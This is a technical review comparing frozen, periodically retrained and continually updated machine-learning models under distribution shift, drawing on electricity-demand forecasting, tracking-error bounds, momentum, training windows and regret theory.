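# Continual Updating Versus Frozen Models Under Distribution Shift

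## Frozen, retrained and continually updated models

Continual updating means repeatedly changing a deployed machine-learning model's parameters in small steps, using data from the stream the model serves. A frozen model keeps the parameters it had at release. Data usually change after release, for example because customers change their habits, instruments age or a disease becomes more common. A distribution shift is a difference like this between training data and later data. Updating lets a model adapt to the shift, but it also exposes the model to noise in the new data and can degrade what it learned from older data that still apply. Which approach gives better predictions depends on how fast the best parameters change, how noisy the new data are, how soon the true outcomes arrive and how much of the older data remains useful.

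Electricity producers, for example, plan their output from forecasts of demand because storage is limited. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes a generalized additive model of the kind that the French utility EDF relies on. The model forecasts demand by adding up several smooth curves, each depending on one or two inputs. The inputs include the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and the demand of the day before and the week before. The parameters are the coefficients that set the height and shape of each curve. Obst and colleagues chose them by minimising a loss, a measure of how bad the forecasts are. The loss was the squared difference between forecast and actual demand, summed over the records from January 2012 to August 2019, plus a penalty that keeps the curves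 smooth.

Another way to choose parameters is to start from existing values and correct them. Take a much cruder forecaster with one parameter, θ, which predicts tomorrow's demand as θ times today's. Suppose θ is 1, today's demand is 50 gigawatts and tomorrow's turns out to be 45. The squared error is 25, and its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with θ, is 2 × (50 − 45) × 50 = 500. A gradient step moves θ against the gradient, by a distance that depends on the step size α. With α = 0.0001, θ falls from 1 to 0.95, and the same input would now give a forecast of 47.5, half as far from the truth. For any number of parameters the step is

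θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇ℓ(θₜ; xₜ, yₜ)

where xₜ is the input at time t, yₜ the true outcome (the label), and ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss. The deployment stream is the sequence of these pairs after release. A demand forecaster gets its labels within a day or so; some other services wait months for theirs, or never get them.

### The three policies

A utility that freezes its forecaster keeps using the 2019 coefficients. A utility that retrains periodically refits the whole model on a stored dataset that includes the newer records, then replaces the deployed version. A utility that updates continually makes small adjustments to the existing coefficients as new demand figures come in. A utility can also combine these policies, for example by refitting every month and making small updates between refits.

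A frozen model can still adapt to new conditions through its inputs. The French model uses yesterday's demand as an input, so a fall in consumption lowers the next forecast without any change to a coefficient. A language model adapts in a similar way when its prompt includes recent documents. But the frozen French model's average error rose from 1.39% of demand between September 2019 and mid-March 2020 to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown. Adding a second model, which corrected each forecast using the pattern of recent errors, only reduced the error to 4.28%.

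Obst and colleagues then updated the parameters for each new forecast, starting from the 2019 coefficients and taking between 50 and 100 gradient steps on the newer data. This cut the first month's error to 2.78%. A Kalman filter, a recursive method that here revised one multiplier per term after each observation, reached 2.73%, but the researchers had supplied the lockdown's start date. Without that date, its error was 3.66%.

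In the evening forecast that they examined closely, the gradient steps appreciably changed only the coefficients on past demand. Before the lockdown, demand regularly rose from Sunday to Monday. During the lockdown, every day resembled a Saturday, so the Monday coefficient dropped and the Saturday one rose. The frozen model still received the previous day's demand, but its rule for turning that figure into a forecast was out of date.

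### Which shifts move the optimal parameters

Within the chosen kind of model, the optimal parameters at time t, written θ*ₜ, are those that minimise the expected loss ℓ(θ; x, y) on pairs (x, y) drawn from the current distribution Pₜ. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) defines them this way for each stretch of a stream over which the distribution stays the same. A shift is a change in Pₜ. It may or may not cause drift, which is a change in θ*ₜ.

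The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts distribution shifts into three categories. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. An unusually mild winter, for example, can cause covariate shift for a demand forecaster. In label shift, the label frequencies, p(y), change while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes.

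Concept shift is the most obvious source of drift. For linear regression, *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) defines it as a change in the regression coefficients, which are the optimal parameters. The lockdown was mostly concept shift, although this depends on the model's inputs. If they included a measure of people's mobility, part of the lockdown's effect would count as an ordinary response to low mobility.

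Label shift usually causes drift too, because the probability of a label given the inputs depends on how common that label is. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a disease whose symptoms stay the same while its prevalence changes. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of infected people and 5% of healthy ones. If 1% of the population is infected, someone who tests positive has about a 15% chance of being infected. If 10% is infected, the chance is 67%. A logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds as a linear function of the inputs, can fully adjust for this change by raising its constant term by about 2.4, without changing its other coefficients.

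Whether covariate shift changes a model's best parameters depends on the model. Suppose the true relation is y = x², without noise, and the inputs are at first uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The best straight line under squared error has slope Cov(x, y)/Var(x). The covariance and the variance are both 1/12, so the slope is 1, and the line is x − 1/6. If the inputs move to the interval from 1 to 2, the covariance becomes 1/4, the variance is still 1/12, and the best line is 3x − 13/6. Both parameters of the line have changed, although the relation between x and y has not. On the new interval, the old line has a mean squared error of 241/180, against 1/180 for the new one. A quadratic model a + bx + cx² has the same optimum on both intervals, a = b = 0 and c = 1, so the same shift causes no drift in its best parameters. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*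 (2021) makes the general point that an over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of the input space.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that when a model can represent the true relation, ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting on the old labelled data, with no correction for the shift, is as good as any method can be with those data, up to a constant factor. They add that today's large models come close to meeting this condition, since they can represent almost any relation.

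Such a model can still be unsafe to freeze. In their bound, the loss above the optimum is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of old examples and the matrices I_S and I_T measure how sensitive the loss is to parameter errors on the old and new inputs, respectively. For the quadratic model, fitted to noisy labels on the first interval, the trace is 3 if the inputs stay there and 255 if they move to the second. Small errors in the fitted coefficients have little effect on the old interval, but their effect grows under extrapolation. A frozen model can therefore get much worse without any drift, and new labels would help by making the parameter estimates more precise, even though the true parameters have not changed.

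Real shifts sometimes do little harm. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, trained a text classifier on a million Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 to predict star ratings. It was right 76.0% of the time on reviews from 2014 to 2018. Training on reviews from those later years instead raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points in any one year. On Yelp reviews, the largest gain was about three points. Koh and colleagues left both time splits out of their benchmark because they wanted shifts that substantially reduce performance. Benchmarks selected this way will tend to overstate how much a typical shift hurts a frozen model.

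### What a fair comparison needs

Predict-then-update evaluation suits streaming data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls it the prequential, or test-then-train, procedure. The model makes a prediction, the evaluator scores it, and only then can the model learn from the label. The model therefore never trains on an example before predicting it, and the score includes the poor predictions just after a change as well as those from stable periods. A random split of the same records would let a model train on Friday's demand and be tested on Thursday's.

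A good score in this test is still weak evidence that the updates are tracking changes in the data. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, examined a popular dataset of 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales, where the task is to predict whether the electricity price will rise or fall. Always predicting a fall, the more common label, is right 58% of the time. Repeating the last label is right 85.3% of the time, because prices rise and fall in long runs, and only two of the adaptive classifiers Žliobaitė ran did better. She also randomly restarted a classifier that ignored its inputs and learned only the majority label. Its accuracy rose with more frequent restarts, from 58% with none to 85% with one after every record. The restarts were unrelated to changes in the market, and helped because they made the classifier forget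 everything but the latest run. A frozen model with the last label among its inputs could exploit the same runs.

A comparison needs a naive rule such as "repeat the last value" as a baseline, and the frozen model should get the same recent inputs as the updated one. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) argues that a neural network's error on a daily stock index means little unless it is compared with the error from repeating yesterday's close on the same test set. A simple rule's ranking can also depend on the unit of analysis. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), a marketplace's production rule, which adjusted last year's figure for the same month by recent momentum, ranked 2nd of 19 methods under one unit and 23rd of 25 under another.

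The comparison also needs a retrained model, because an updated model may beat a frozen one only by using newer data, which periodic retraining would also use. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (He, Uhrweiller and Sick, 2026) tested all three policies on 95 generators, consumers and residual loads in a regional German grid. The frozen models, trained on the first 104 days, had an average error of 0.165 in the final month, on a scale where 1 is a site's rated or peak capacity. Models retrained on all the data up to that month had an error of 0.142. Six methods of continual updating had errors from 0.135 to 0.161, so all of them beat the frozen models but only two beat the retrained ones. Those two methods penalized changes to parameters that had been important for earlier data.

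The result is less decisive than it looks. The 104-day training set leaves out most of the seasons, so part of the frozen models' deficit probably reflects too little data. A utility with several years of records would have a stronger frozen model to start with. The best updating method beat retraining by 0.007, a small lead given that the standard deviation between sites was about 0.08. He and colleagues also held every model fixed during the test month and did not compare the models with a naive rule.

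Schulz, Hanck and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conditional Vine Copulas*, compared updating with retraining on half-hourly electricity demand, net of local generation, in five regions of Great Britain during 2018, treating the data as if it were arriving live. They graded their probabilistic forecasts on four scores, where lower is better. Refitting every month gave a better energy score (1.3591) than updating after every observation without refits (1.3716), but updating alone did better on the other three scores. Doing both was best on all four, with an energy score of 1.2580. Without refits, the coefficients drifted away from the refitted values over the year, and Schulz and colleagues conclude that updating complements retraining rather than replacing it. They did not test a frozen model, so their results don't show how much either policy improves on leaving the model unchanged.

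Theorists express such comparisons as regret, which is the learner's cumulative loss minus that of a comparator. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (2026) describes the classical measure, in which the comparator is one fixed set of parameters, such as the frozen model's. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls the measure dynamic regret when the comparator is a sequence of parameters that may change at every step.

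The best fixed model can have a much higher loss than the best moving sequence of models. If the inputs of the straight-line example spend half their time on each interval, the best single line is 2x − 2/3, with a mean squared error of 16/180. Switching to the best line for each interval reduces the error to 1/180. A learner that matches the best fixed line has no regret against it, but its loss is sixteen times that of the moving sequence.

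## When a moving optimum makes updating worthwhile

A frozen model's error grows as the optimal parameters move away from the released ones. Updating gives better predictions once that error exceeds the updated model's error from noise and lag.

### Noise and lag

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the tracking error, which is the expected squared distance between the current parameters θₜ and the optimal parameters θ*ₜ. For gradient steps of constant size, they prove that

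E‖θₜ − θ*ₜ‖² ≲ (1 − μη)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*₀‖² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/μη)²

The sign ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a fixed numerical factor, and η is the step size, written α in the gradient step above. The strong-convexity constant μ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss, so at distance d from the optimum, the loss is at least μd²/2 above its minimum. The smoothness constant L is an upper limit on the curvature, and the bound requires η to be at most 1/(2L). σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the gradient noise, which is the difference between the gradient on the sampled data and the gradient of the expected loss. Δ² is an upper limit on the expected squared distance that the optimum moves in one step.

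The first term is the error left over from release, which each update multiplies by 1 − μη. The second is the effect of noise, which moves the parameters in random directions, and moves them further when the steps are larger. The third is the lag behind the moving optimum. Each update closes a fraction of about μη of the gap to the optimum, while the optimum moves up to Δ further away. These two effects balance when the gap is Δ/(μη), and the third term is the square of this gap.

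A larger step reduces the lag and increases the noise, so no choice of η removes both. Their sum is smallest at

η* = min{1/2L, (2Δ²/μσ²)^(1/3)}

Cutler and colleagues distinguish two regimes by the drift-to-noise ratio, Δ/σ. If the ratio is at least √(μ/(16L³)), the best step is the largest allowed, 1/(2L), and noise hardly affects the choice. If the ratio is lower, the cube-root formula applies, and the lowest error is proportional to (Δσ²/μ²)^(2/3). In this regime, doubling the drift raises the best step by 59%, and doubling σ lowers it by 37%. When μ and L are both 1, the boundary lies at Δ = σ/4. Moving a quarter of a noise standard deviation between consecutive labels would be very fast for an optimum, so many services probably fall in the low-ratio regime.

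Tracking can be pointless when the optimum moves extremely fast. *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods* (2020) covers smooth convex losses without assuming strong convexity, and bounds the size of the gradient instead of the distance to the optimum. If the optimum moves about as far in one step as its whole range, gradient descent with a pull towards a fixed centre has a worse guarantee than staying at that centre, because by the time an update has used a label, the optimum could be anywhere in that range. This compares two upper bounds, not actual errors.

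In the low regime η* is small, so constant steps of size η* are slow to correct a large initial error. Cutler and colleagues show that a decaying schedule is faster. The step size starts at 1/(2L), stays fixed for a number of updates, then moves halfway towards η*, and the
process repeats. With L = 1 and η* = 0.01, the step sizes are 0.5, 0.255, 0.1325 and so on. If D is the initial squared distance and ε the lowest steady error, constant steps need about (σ²/(μ²ε)) log(D/ε) updates to get within a constant factor of ε, while the schedule needs about (L/μ) log(D/ε) + σ²/(μ²ε). D is small for a well-fitted model at release, so the schedule should matter most after a sudden change.

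The schedule levels off at η* and does not go to zero. This matters because steps that shrink in proportion to 1/i, where i counts the updates, converge on a fixed optimum but lose the ability to follow a moving one, as Yuan, Ying and Sayed (2016) explain in *On the Influence of Momentum Acceleration on Online Learning*.

Expected error is an average over many runs, but a live service runs only once, so Cutler and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In this version, the noise and lag terms grow by a factor proportional to log(e/δ). It assumes light-tailed noise and drift, under which a jump like the French lockdown would be extremely unlikely.

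A cleverer method than constant steps would improve the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) studies a one-parameter model with Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let W be the sum of the optimum's squared moves over T steps. When each observation measures the optimum directly, a well-chosen constant step keeps the total squared error below 2(σ²T)^(2/3)W^(1/3). Over a wide range of W, no method can guarantee an error below 1/4096 of (σ²T)^(2/3)W^(1/3), even if it sees every observation before estimating anything. These bounds establish how the worst-case error scales with drift and noise, but they leave its exact size uncertain by a factor of about 8,000.

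Khodadadian also allows for noise that persists from one observation to the next. A run of errors in the same direction looks like drift. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with each further observation, the bound on total error roughly doubles and the best step size falls by about 31%.

### Break-even in a one-number model

An upper bound on the updated model's error cannot show exactly when updating overtakes freezing. A model with a single parameter can. Suppose each label is yₜ = θ*ₜ + noise, where the noise has variance σ² and θ*ₜ follows a random walk whose steps have variance q. The updated model predicts yₜ with its current value θₜ, sees the label, and moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

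θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α(yₜ − θₜ)

This is a gradient step on half the squared error, for which μ and L are both 1. It also makes θₜ an exponential average of past labels, with weights α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on, from newest to oldest. Averaging over a fixed window involves the same trade-off. Each label arrives before the next prediction; a delay would add to the lag.

After one update, the distance between θ and the optimum is 1 − α times the old distance, plus α times the noise, minus the optimum's latest move. These three parts are independent, so their variances add. If Pₜ is the tracking error, then

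Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)² Pₜ + α²σ² + q

and setting Pₜ₊₁ equal to Pₜ gives the steady error

P = (α²σ² + q) / (α(2 − α))

A frozen model that starts at the optimum has an error of tq after t steps, so it has a lower error than the steadily updated model until about step P/q.

If σ² = 1 and q = 0.0001, the optimum typically moves 0.01 per step, a hundredth of the noise in one label. With α = 0.01, the steady error is 0.010 and updating overtakes freezing near step 100. With α = 0.1, the error is 0.053 and updating overtakes freezing near step 530. With α = 0.5, the error is 0.33 and updating doesn't overtake freezing until about step 3,300. Since the drift is the same in all three cases, an updating scheme that loses to a frozen model over a thousand steps may just have too large a step size.

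If both models start at the optimum, the updated model takes some time to reach its steady error, and with α = 0.01 the two errors cross earlier, near step 80. By then the updated model has accumulated more error than the frozen one. Its cumulative error stays higher until about step 130, so it has positive regret against the frozen model until then.

A real frozen model starts some distance from the optimum. If it was fitted to n labels from a stable period, its initial error is σ²/n. With 1,000 labels that is 0.001, which moves the break-even point from step 100 to about step 90. With only 100 labels the initial error is 0.01, about as large as the updated model's steady error, so freezing has almost no advantage even at the start. The frozen models for the German grid were probably a practical example of this, because their training period was short.

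The difference can also be hard to see in a service's measured loss, because label noise adds σ² to both models' squared prediction errors. At step 100, both losses are about 1.01. At step 1,000, the frozen model's loss is 1.10 and the updated model's is still 1.01, about 8% lower. A short trial could easily fail to show a benefit that becomes substantial over a year.

### Steady drift and drift that returns

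The tracking bound describes drift only by the size of its steps. Their direction matters just as much. Suppose that the optimum again moves 0.01 per step, but always the same way, as it might when a market grows. The frozen model's error is now (0.01t)², which is 1 after 100 steps instead of 0.01. The updated model settles at a distance of 0.01/α behind the optimum, so its steady error is

ασ²/(2 − α) + (0.01/α)²

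With σ² = 1, the error is smallest at a step size of α ≈ 0.07, where it equals 0.057. Updating starts to outperform freezing near step 24. For the same drift and noise, the cube-root formula gives a step size of 0.058 and an error of 0.059, which is nearly as low.

The same formula gives a step of 0.058 for the random walk, although the best step there is about 0.01. The bound has to cover an optimum that keeps moving in one direction, so the steps it gives are too large for one that moves randomly. If the kind of drift is unknown, α = 0.07 is safer than α = 0.01. Using 0.07 on the random walk gives an error of about 0.037 instead of 0.010, while using 0.01 on the steady drift gives an error of about 1.0 instead of 0.057.

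Much change is temporary, such as a rise in demand during a cold spell or a passing fashion. Suppose the optimum varies around a fixed mean with variance V, and its values k steps apart have correlation ρᵏ. A model frozen at the mean has a constant error of V. The exponential average may do better or worse, depending on the following condition, which we calculated for this report.

Write a for 1 − α. The expected squared difference between the exponential average and the current optimum has four parts:

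- V, the variance of the optimum itself
- ασ²/(1 + a), from the noise in the labels
- αV(1 + aρ)/((1 + a)(1 − aρ)), from the past movements of the optimum that the average has absorbed
- −2αVρ/(1 − aρ), from the correlation between the average and the current optimum

Updating wins if the last three add up to less than zero. Multiplying them by (1 + a)(1 − aρ)/α turns this into

σ²(1 − aρ) < V((2 + a)ρ − 1)

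As α shrinks towards zero, a rises towards 1. The left side then falls and the right side rises, so very small steps make the condition easiest to meet. In that limit it becomes

ρ > 1/3 and V/σ² > (1 − ρ)/(3ρ − 1)

If both parts hold, the exponential average beats the frozen mean at a small enough step size; otherwise, it loses at every step size.

For example, with ρ = 0.5 the threshold is V = σ². For V = 2 and σ² = 1, a step of 0.15 lowers the error from 2 to 1.96, but a step of 0.5 raises it to 2.11. For V = 0.5 with the same σ², even a step of 0.01 raises the error from 0.5 to 0.503.

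The condition can fail even when changes last quite a long time. Let ρ = 0.98, so that a departure from the mean takes 34 steps to fade by half, and let V = 0.0025. The optimum then typically moves by 0.01 per step, as in the two earlier examples. With σ² = 1, updating helps only if V exceeds 0.0103, which is about four times its value here.

| Movement of the optimum, typically 0.01 per step | Frozen model's error after t steps | Best α | Updated model's steady error | Updating overtakes freezing |
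|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.0001t | 0.010 | 0.010 | near step 100 |
| Steady, in one direction | 0.0001t² | 0.07 | 0.057 | near step 24 |
| Returning to a mean (ρ = 0.98) | 0.0025, if frozen at the mean | none | above 0.0025 for every α | never |

So an estimate of how fast the optimum moves is not enough to decide whether to update. The first and third kinds of movement look much alike over a few dozen steps, but they require opposite policies over several hundred.

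The comparison also depends on the parameter value at which the model was frozen. Training on a long history puts the parameter near the optimum's mean. Training on one short stretch may leave it at a temporary value of the optimum, and its long-run error then averages 2V instead of V. In that case, very small updates would help by gradually bringing the parameter to the mean.

### Setting the step size

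The Kalman filter chooses the step from the drift and the noise. It keeps a running estimate of its own uncertainty, P, alongside the parameter. For the random walk, the filter performs four operations for each label:

1. It adds q to P, because the optimum may have moved.
2. It computes the gain K = P/(P + σ²), which serves as the step size.
3. It moves the parameter a fraction K of the way towards the label.
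4. It multiplies P by 1 − K, because the label has reduced the uncertainty.

When P is large compared with the noise, the gain is near 1 and the filter takes large steps. The gain falls as P falls, much as the step does in the decaying schedule. If q is zero and the filter starts with no information, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the estimate is the ordinary average of all the labels and responds less and less to new ones. If q is positive, the gain settles at the value that satisfies K²/(1 − K) = q/σ². For small q/σ² this is roughly √(q/σ²), or 0.01 in the example, which is also the best constant step.

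The same recursion can include a return to the mean if the filter multiplies the parameter's distance from the mean by ρ after each label. Given the right mean, ρ, V and σ², this filter cannot do worse on average than the frozen mean. In the example with ρ = 0.5, V = 2 and σ² = 1, its error is 1.66, against 2 for the frozen mean and 1.96 for the best exponential average. With ρ = 0.98 and V = 0.0025, its error is about 5% lower than the frozen mean's. An exponential average that does worse than a frozen model is therefore weak evidence against updating in general, because a rule that pulls the parameters towards their released values may still do better than the frozen model.

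The filter's advantage depends on correct values for q and σ². The Kalman filter in the French demand forecasts, for example, did worse without the lockdown's start date. For the random walk with q = 0.0001, setting the filter's q a hundred times too large gives a steady error of about 0.05, five times the minimum, and nearly all of it is noise. Setting q a hundred times too small gives about the same error, but nearly all of it is lag.

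An operator can estimate the drift from the data stream. In *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data*, Titsias and Galashov (2023) apply a Kalman filter to the final, linear layer of a neural network. One coefficient sets how strongly the filter discounts older information, and they adjust it by gradient steps as data arrive. They demonstrate the method on image-classification streams, including CIFAR-100.

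Another option is to run several copies of the model at once, each with a different step size. Khodadadian's method uses steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, with 11 copies for a stream of 1,000 observations. It averages their predictions, giving more weight to the copies that have been closest to the truth so far. Its total error exceeds that of the best single copy by at most 8B² log(11), where B is the radius of a region known to contain the optimum. To score the copies, the method needs an extra, unbiased observation of the optimum at every step. In the one-number model, a label could provide this observation if it were bounded. An ordinary stream doesn't provide direct observations of the optimal values for a model with many parameters.

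### Momentum under drift

Neural networks are usually trained with a variant of the gradient step. One variant, momentum, adds to each step a fraction β of the previous change in the parameters, often with β = 0.9. Earlier gradients therefore continue to influence the direction, even when the optimum has moved and they are out of date.

Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, prove that momentum can cause unavoidable lag. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes gradient steps on sampled data without momentum. In their upper bound, momentum multiplies the initial-error term by 1/(1 − β)² and the noise term by 1/(1 − β), or factors of 100 and 10 at β = 0.9. Their lower bound uses an optimum that jumps back and forth between two points. When the step size is subject to a limit proportional to (1 − β)²/L,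 momentum needs on the order of L/(μ(1 − β)) steps to recover from a jump. If L/μ = 10 and β = 0.9, that is on the order of 100 steps, compared with on the order of 10 for plain SGD at its largest allowed step.

This result depends on the limit on the step size. In the same proof, the recovery time is about (1 − β)/(μ × step size), so more momentum speeds up recovery when the step size is fixed. The recovery time grows with β only because the largest permitted step size shrinks faster than 1 − β. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can be conservative in practice, and they do not enforce it in their main experiments.

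Those experiments follow a moving optimum in 100 dimensions for 5,000 steps. At a step size of 0.1, with a noise variance of 0.8 and β = 0.9, the mean tracking error over 20 runs was 4.3 for plain SGD, 40.7 for heavy-ball momentum and 21.4 for Nesterov momentum. With β = 0.99, the heavy-ball error was 401. Plain SGD also did better in linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. In the better-conditioned of two logistic regressions, its accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 69.3% for each form of momentum.

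All methods used the same nominal step size, which complicates the comparison. Yuan and colleagues had proved that, for small steps, fixed optima and β not too close to 1, momentum behaves almost exactly like plain SGD with the step size divided by 1 − β. A step of 0.01 with β = 0.9 therefore acts like a plain step of 0.1. The new results fit this closely. Heavy-ball momentum at 0.01 had errors of 0.50, 2.36 and 3.90 at the three noise levels, and plain SGD at 0.1 had errors of 0.53, 2.54 and 4.29. With β = 0.99 and a nominal step of 0.1, the equivalent plain step would be 10, far beyond any stable value. Much of momentum's deficit in these experiments comes from effective steps that were too large for the noise.

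This reading also explains the settings in which momentum beat plain SGD. At a step of 0.01 with β = 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.1, heavy-ball momentum had an error of 0.34 and plain SGD 1.04. The formula for steady drift gives nearly the same values, 1.05 for a plain step of 0.01 and 0.35 for one of 0.02, and the difference comes almost entirely from the larger step reducing the lag. Sahu and colleagues instead attribute such cases to the averaging of noise. The formula's close match is odd, because the paper describes the drift as a random walk, for which the expected error of plain SGD would be 0.055. In a second set of runs, with heavier-tailed random steps, plain SGD did have an error of 0.056, and it beat momentum in every setting. Whether momentum helped seems to have depended on whether the drift made a larger step better.

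A team that moves from training to continual updating should therefore tune the step size divided by 1 − β, not just the step size. Sahu and colleagues also suggest clearing the accumulated momentum when new gradients keep pointing against it, but they have not analysed this rule.

Adam, the usual optimizer for large networks, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter, based on a running average of squared gradients. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan et al., 2026) finds a similar trade-off. In simulations of least squares and three non-convex problems, plain SGD tracked the optimum better when drift was high and noise low, and Adam did better when noise was high and drift low. The paper's bounds also suggest why a larger ε, the constant Adam adds to the denominator of each step, can stabilize it after a change. A larger ε dampens fluctuations in the individual step sizes,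 although it also makes the steps smaller.

### What carries over to deep networks

A strongly convex loss has a single optimum and rises in every direction around it. Deep networks lack this property. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives different parameters but the same predictions, so there is no unique θ* from which to measure distance. In their neural-network experiment, Sahu, Hogan and Wells avoided this problem by comparing the predictions of the moving target network with those of the network tracking it.

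Many directions in a deep network's parameter space also have almost no curvature. Since μ appears in the denominator of both the noise and the lag term, the bound becomes useless as μ approaches zero. The predictions may still be good, because moving along a flat direction hardly changes the loss. Sahu, Hogan and Wells expect their proof to extend to weaker conditions, such as strong convexity near the optimum, but have not proved this. *Adapt or Forget* includes a result for Adam that does not assume convexity. It bounds the average size of a form of the gradient, which shows how close the parameters are to a point where updates would stop, but not how good the predictions are there.

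The second failed assumption is that the drift is known. The best step size depends on the drift Δ and the gradient noise σ. Repeated samples at the same parameters give an estimate of σ, but no one observes the optimal parameters of a deep network, so Δ must be inferred from indirect evidence, such as the predict-then-update loss at different step sizes. The drift may also change, from almost nothing for months to a large jump in a week. The bound also assumes that gradients are correct on average for the current distribution, which does not hold when labels are late or missing.

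The theory applies best when only the last layer is updated and the others stay fixed. If that layer is linear and is trained with a squared loss and a penalty on large weights, the problem is strongly convex and has one optimum at any time. The filter that Titsias and Galashov use on the final layer relies on this linear structure. Updating only that layer limits what the model can adapt to, since the fixed layers may not represent whatever has become relevant, but it lets an operator estimate the noise, the lag and the break-even point.

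## How much of the past to learn from

In an exponential average, the step size determines how quickly old labels lose their influence. An operator can also fit the model only to a window of the w most recent labels. Noise has a large effect on the fit when the window is short, because it contains few labels, but a long window includes labels from a time when the optimum was different.

### The best window for a drifting optimum

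In the one-number model, a windowed forecaster predicts the average of the last w labels. The errors in those labels are independent, each with variance σ², so they partly cancel and the average has a noise variance of σ²/w.

The average also lags behind the optimum. The optimum's latest move came after every label in the window, so the average misses all of it. A move halfway through the window came after half of the labels, so the average misses half of it. The missed fraction falls evenly from 1 for the newest move to 0 for a move at the start of the window, and the mean of its square is 1/3. In a random walk each of the w moves has variance q, so the lag adds qw/3:

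error ≈ σ²/w + qw/3

The error is smallest where its derivative, −σ²/w² + q/3, equals zero. This happens at

w = √(3σ²/q)

With σ² = 1 and q = 0.0001, the best window is about 173 labels long, and its error is 0.0115. This is slightly more than the 0.010 of the best exponential average, because a window gives its oldest label as much weight as its newest. The exact length matters little, since a window half or twice as long raises the error by only 25%.

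Other kinds of drift need windows of different lengths. If the optimum moves 0.01 per step, always in the same direction, the lag is about half the window's length times 0.01, and the best window has only 27 labels. If the optimum keeps returning to a fixed mean, the best window may be the entire history. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.98, where a model frozen at the mean beat every exponential average, lengthening the window always reduces the error towards that of the frozen model.

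### Choosing the window from the data

Operators seldom know σ² or q, but they can estimate a window's error by comparing the average of the newest w labels with the average of the w labels before them. In a random walk, the squared difference between the two averages has expected value 2σ²/w + 2qw/3, which is twice the window's tracking error. An operator can compute this difference at many points in the stream for windows of 25, 50, 100 and 200 labels, and choose the length with the smallest mean squared difference.

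This rule also works tolerably well for steady drift, although it counts the lag's contribution twice. The resulting window is about 22 labels instead of 27, which raises the error by about 5%. The rule can fail badly when the optimum returns to a mean, because two long averages will both be close to the mean, and therefore to each other, even if the optimum is far from the mean most of the time.

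Predict-then-update evaluation avoids this problem. The operator can run several windows side by side, as Khodadadian does with step sizes, and use the one with the lowest loss so far. But this takes a lot of data. In the random-walk example, a window of 50 labels has an expected loss of 1.022 and a window of 173 labels has 1.012, and telling them apart reliably would take several thousand labels. If the rate of drift changes every few hundred steps, the choice of window will always be out of date.

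In *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, Jain and Shenoy (2024) recount how the theory of training windows developed. Work in the 1990s typically recommended training only on recent data. In 2012, Mohri and Muñoz Medina introduced a measure of how much the distribution had changed, which let a learner use older data too. Under this approach, an example's age matters less than how much the distribution has changed since it was collected.

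### What regret theory guarantees

A random walk is a strong assumption about how the optimum moves. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, replace it with a variation budget, V_T, which limits the total change in the expected loss over T steps. Each step's change is the largest at any parameter value. The budget allows a few large jumps, continual small changes or a mixture of the two. They compare the learner with the best sequence of parameters, which can change at every step.

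Their method takes an algorithm that does well against the best fixed parameters and restarts it every Δ steps. One such algorithm is online gradient descent, for which Zinkevich proved in 2003 that regret against the best fixed choice grows no faster than √T for convex losses. With restarts, the regret against the moving sequence satisfies

regret ≤ ⌈T/Δ⌉ G(Δ) + 2ΔV_T

where G(Δ) is the algorithm's worst regret against the best fixed parameters within a block of Δ steps. The first term is the cost of learning afresh in each block. The second term limits how much worse the best fixed parameters in each block can be than the moving optimum. Longer blocks reduce the first term and increase the second, which is the same trade-off as for a window.

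If G(Δ) grows as √Δ, the best block length is proportional to (T/V_T)^(2/3), and the regret is of order V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower order for convex losses with noisy gradients. For a million steps and a budget of 1,000, the blocks should be on the order of 100 steps long. For strongly convex losses, the achievable regret is of order √(V_T T), compared with log T when nothing changes. Even a small, constant budget therefore increases regret substantially, since over a million steps √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

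These rates imply that the average regret per step goes to zero if V_T grows more slowly than T. Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this if V_T grows in proportion to T, as it does for a random walk with constant q and for most of the changing systems that researchers study with Kalman filters. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) extends variation budgets to nonconvex losses but still assumes that the average variation goes to zero.

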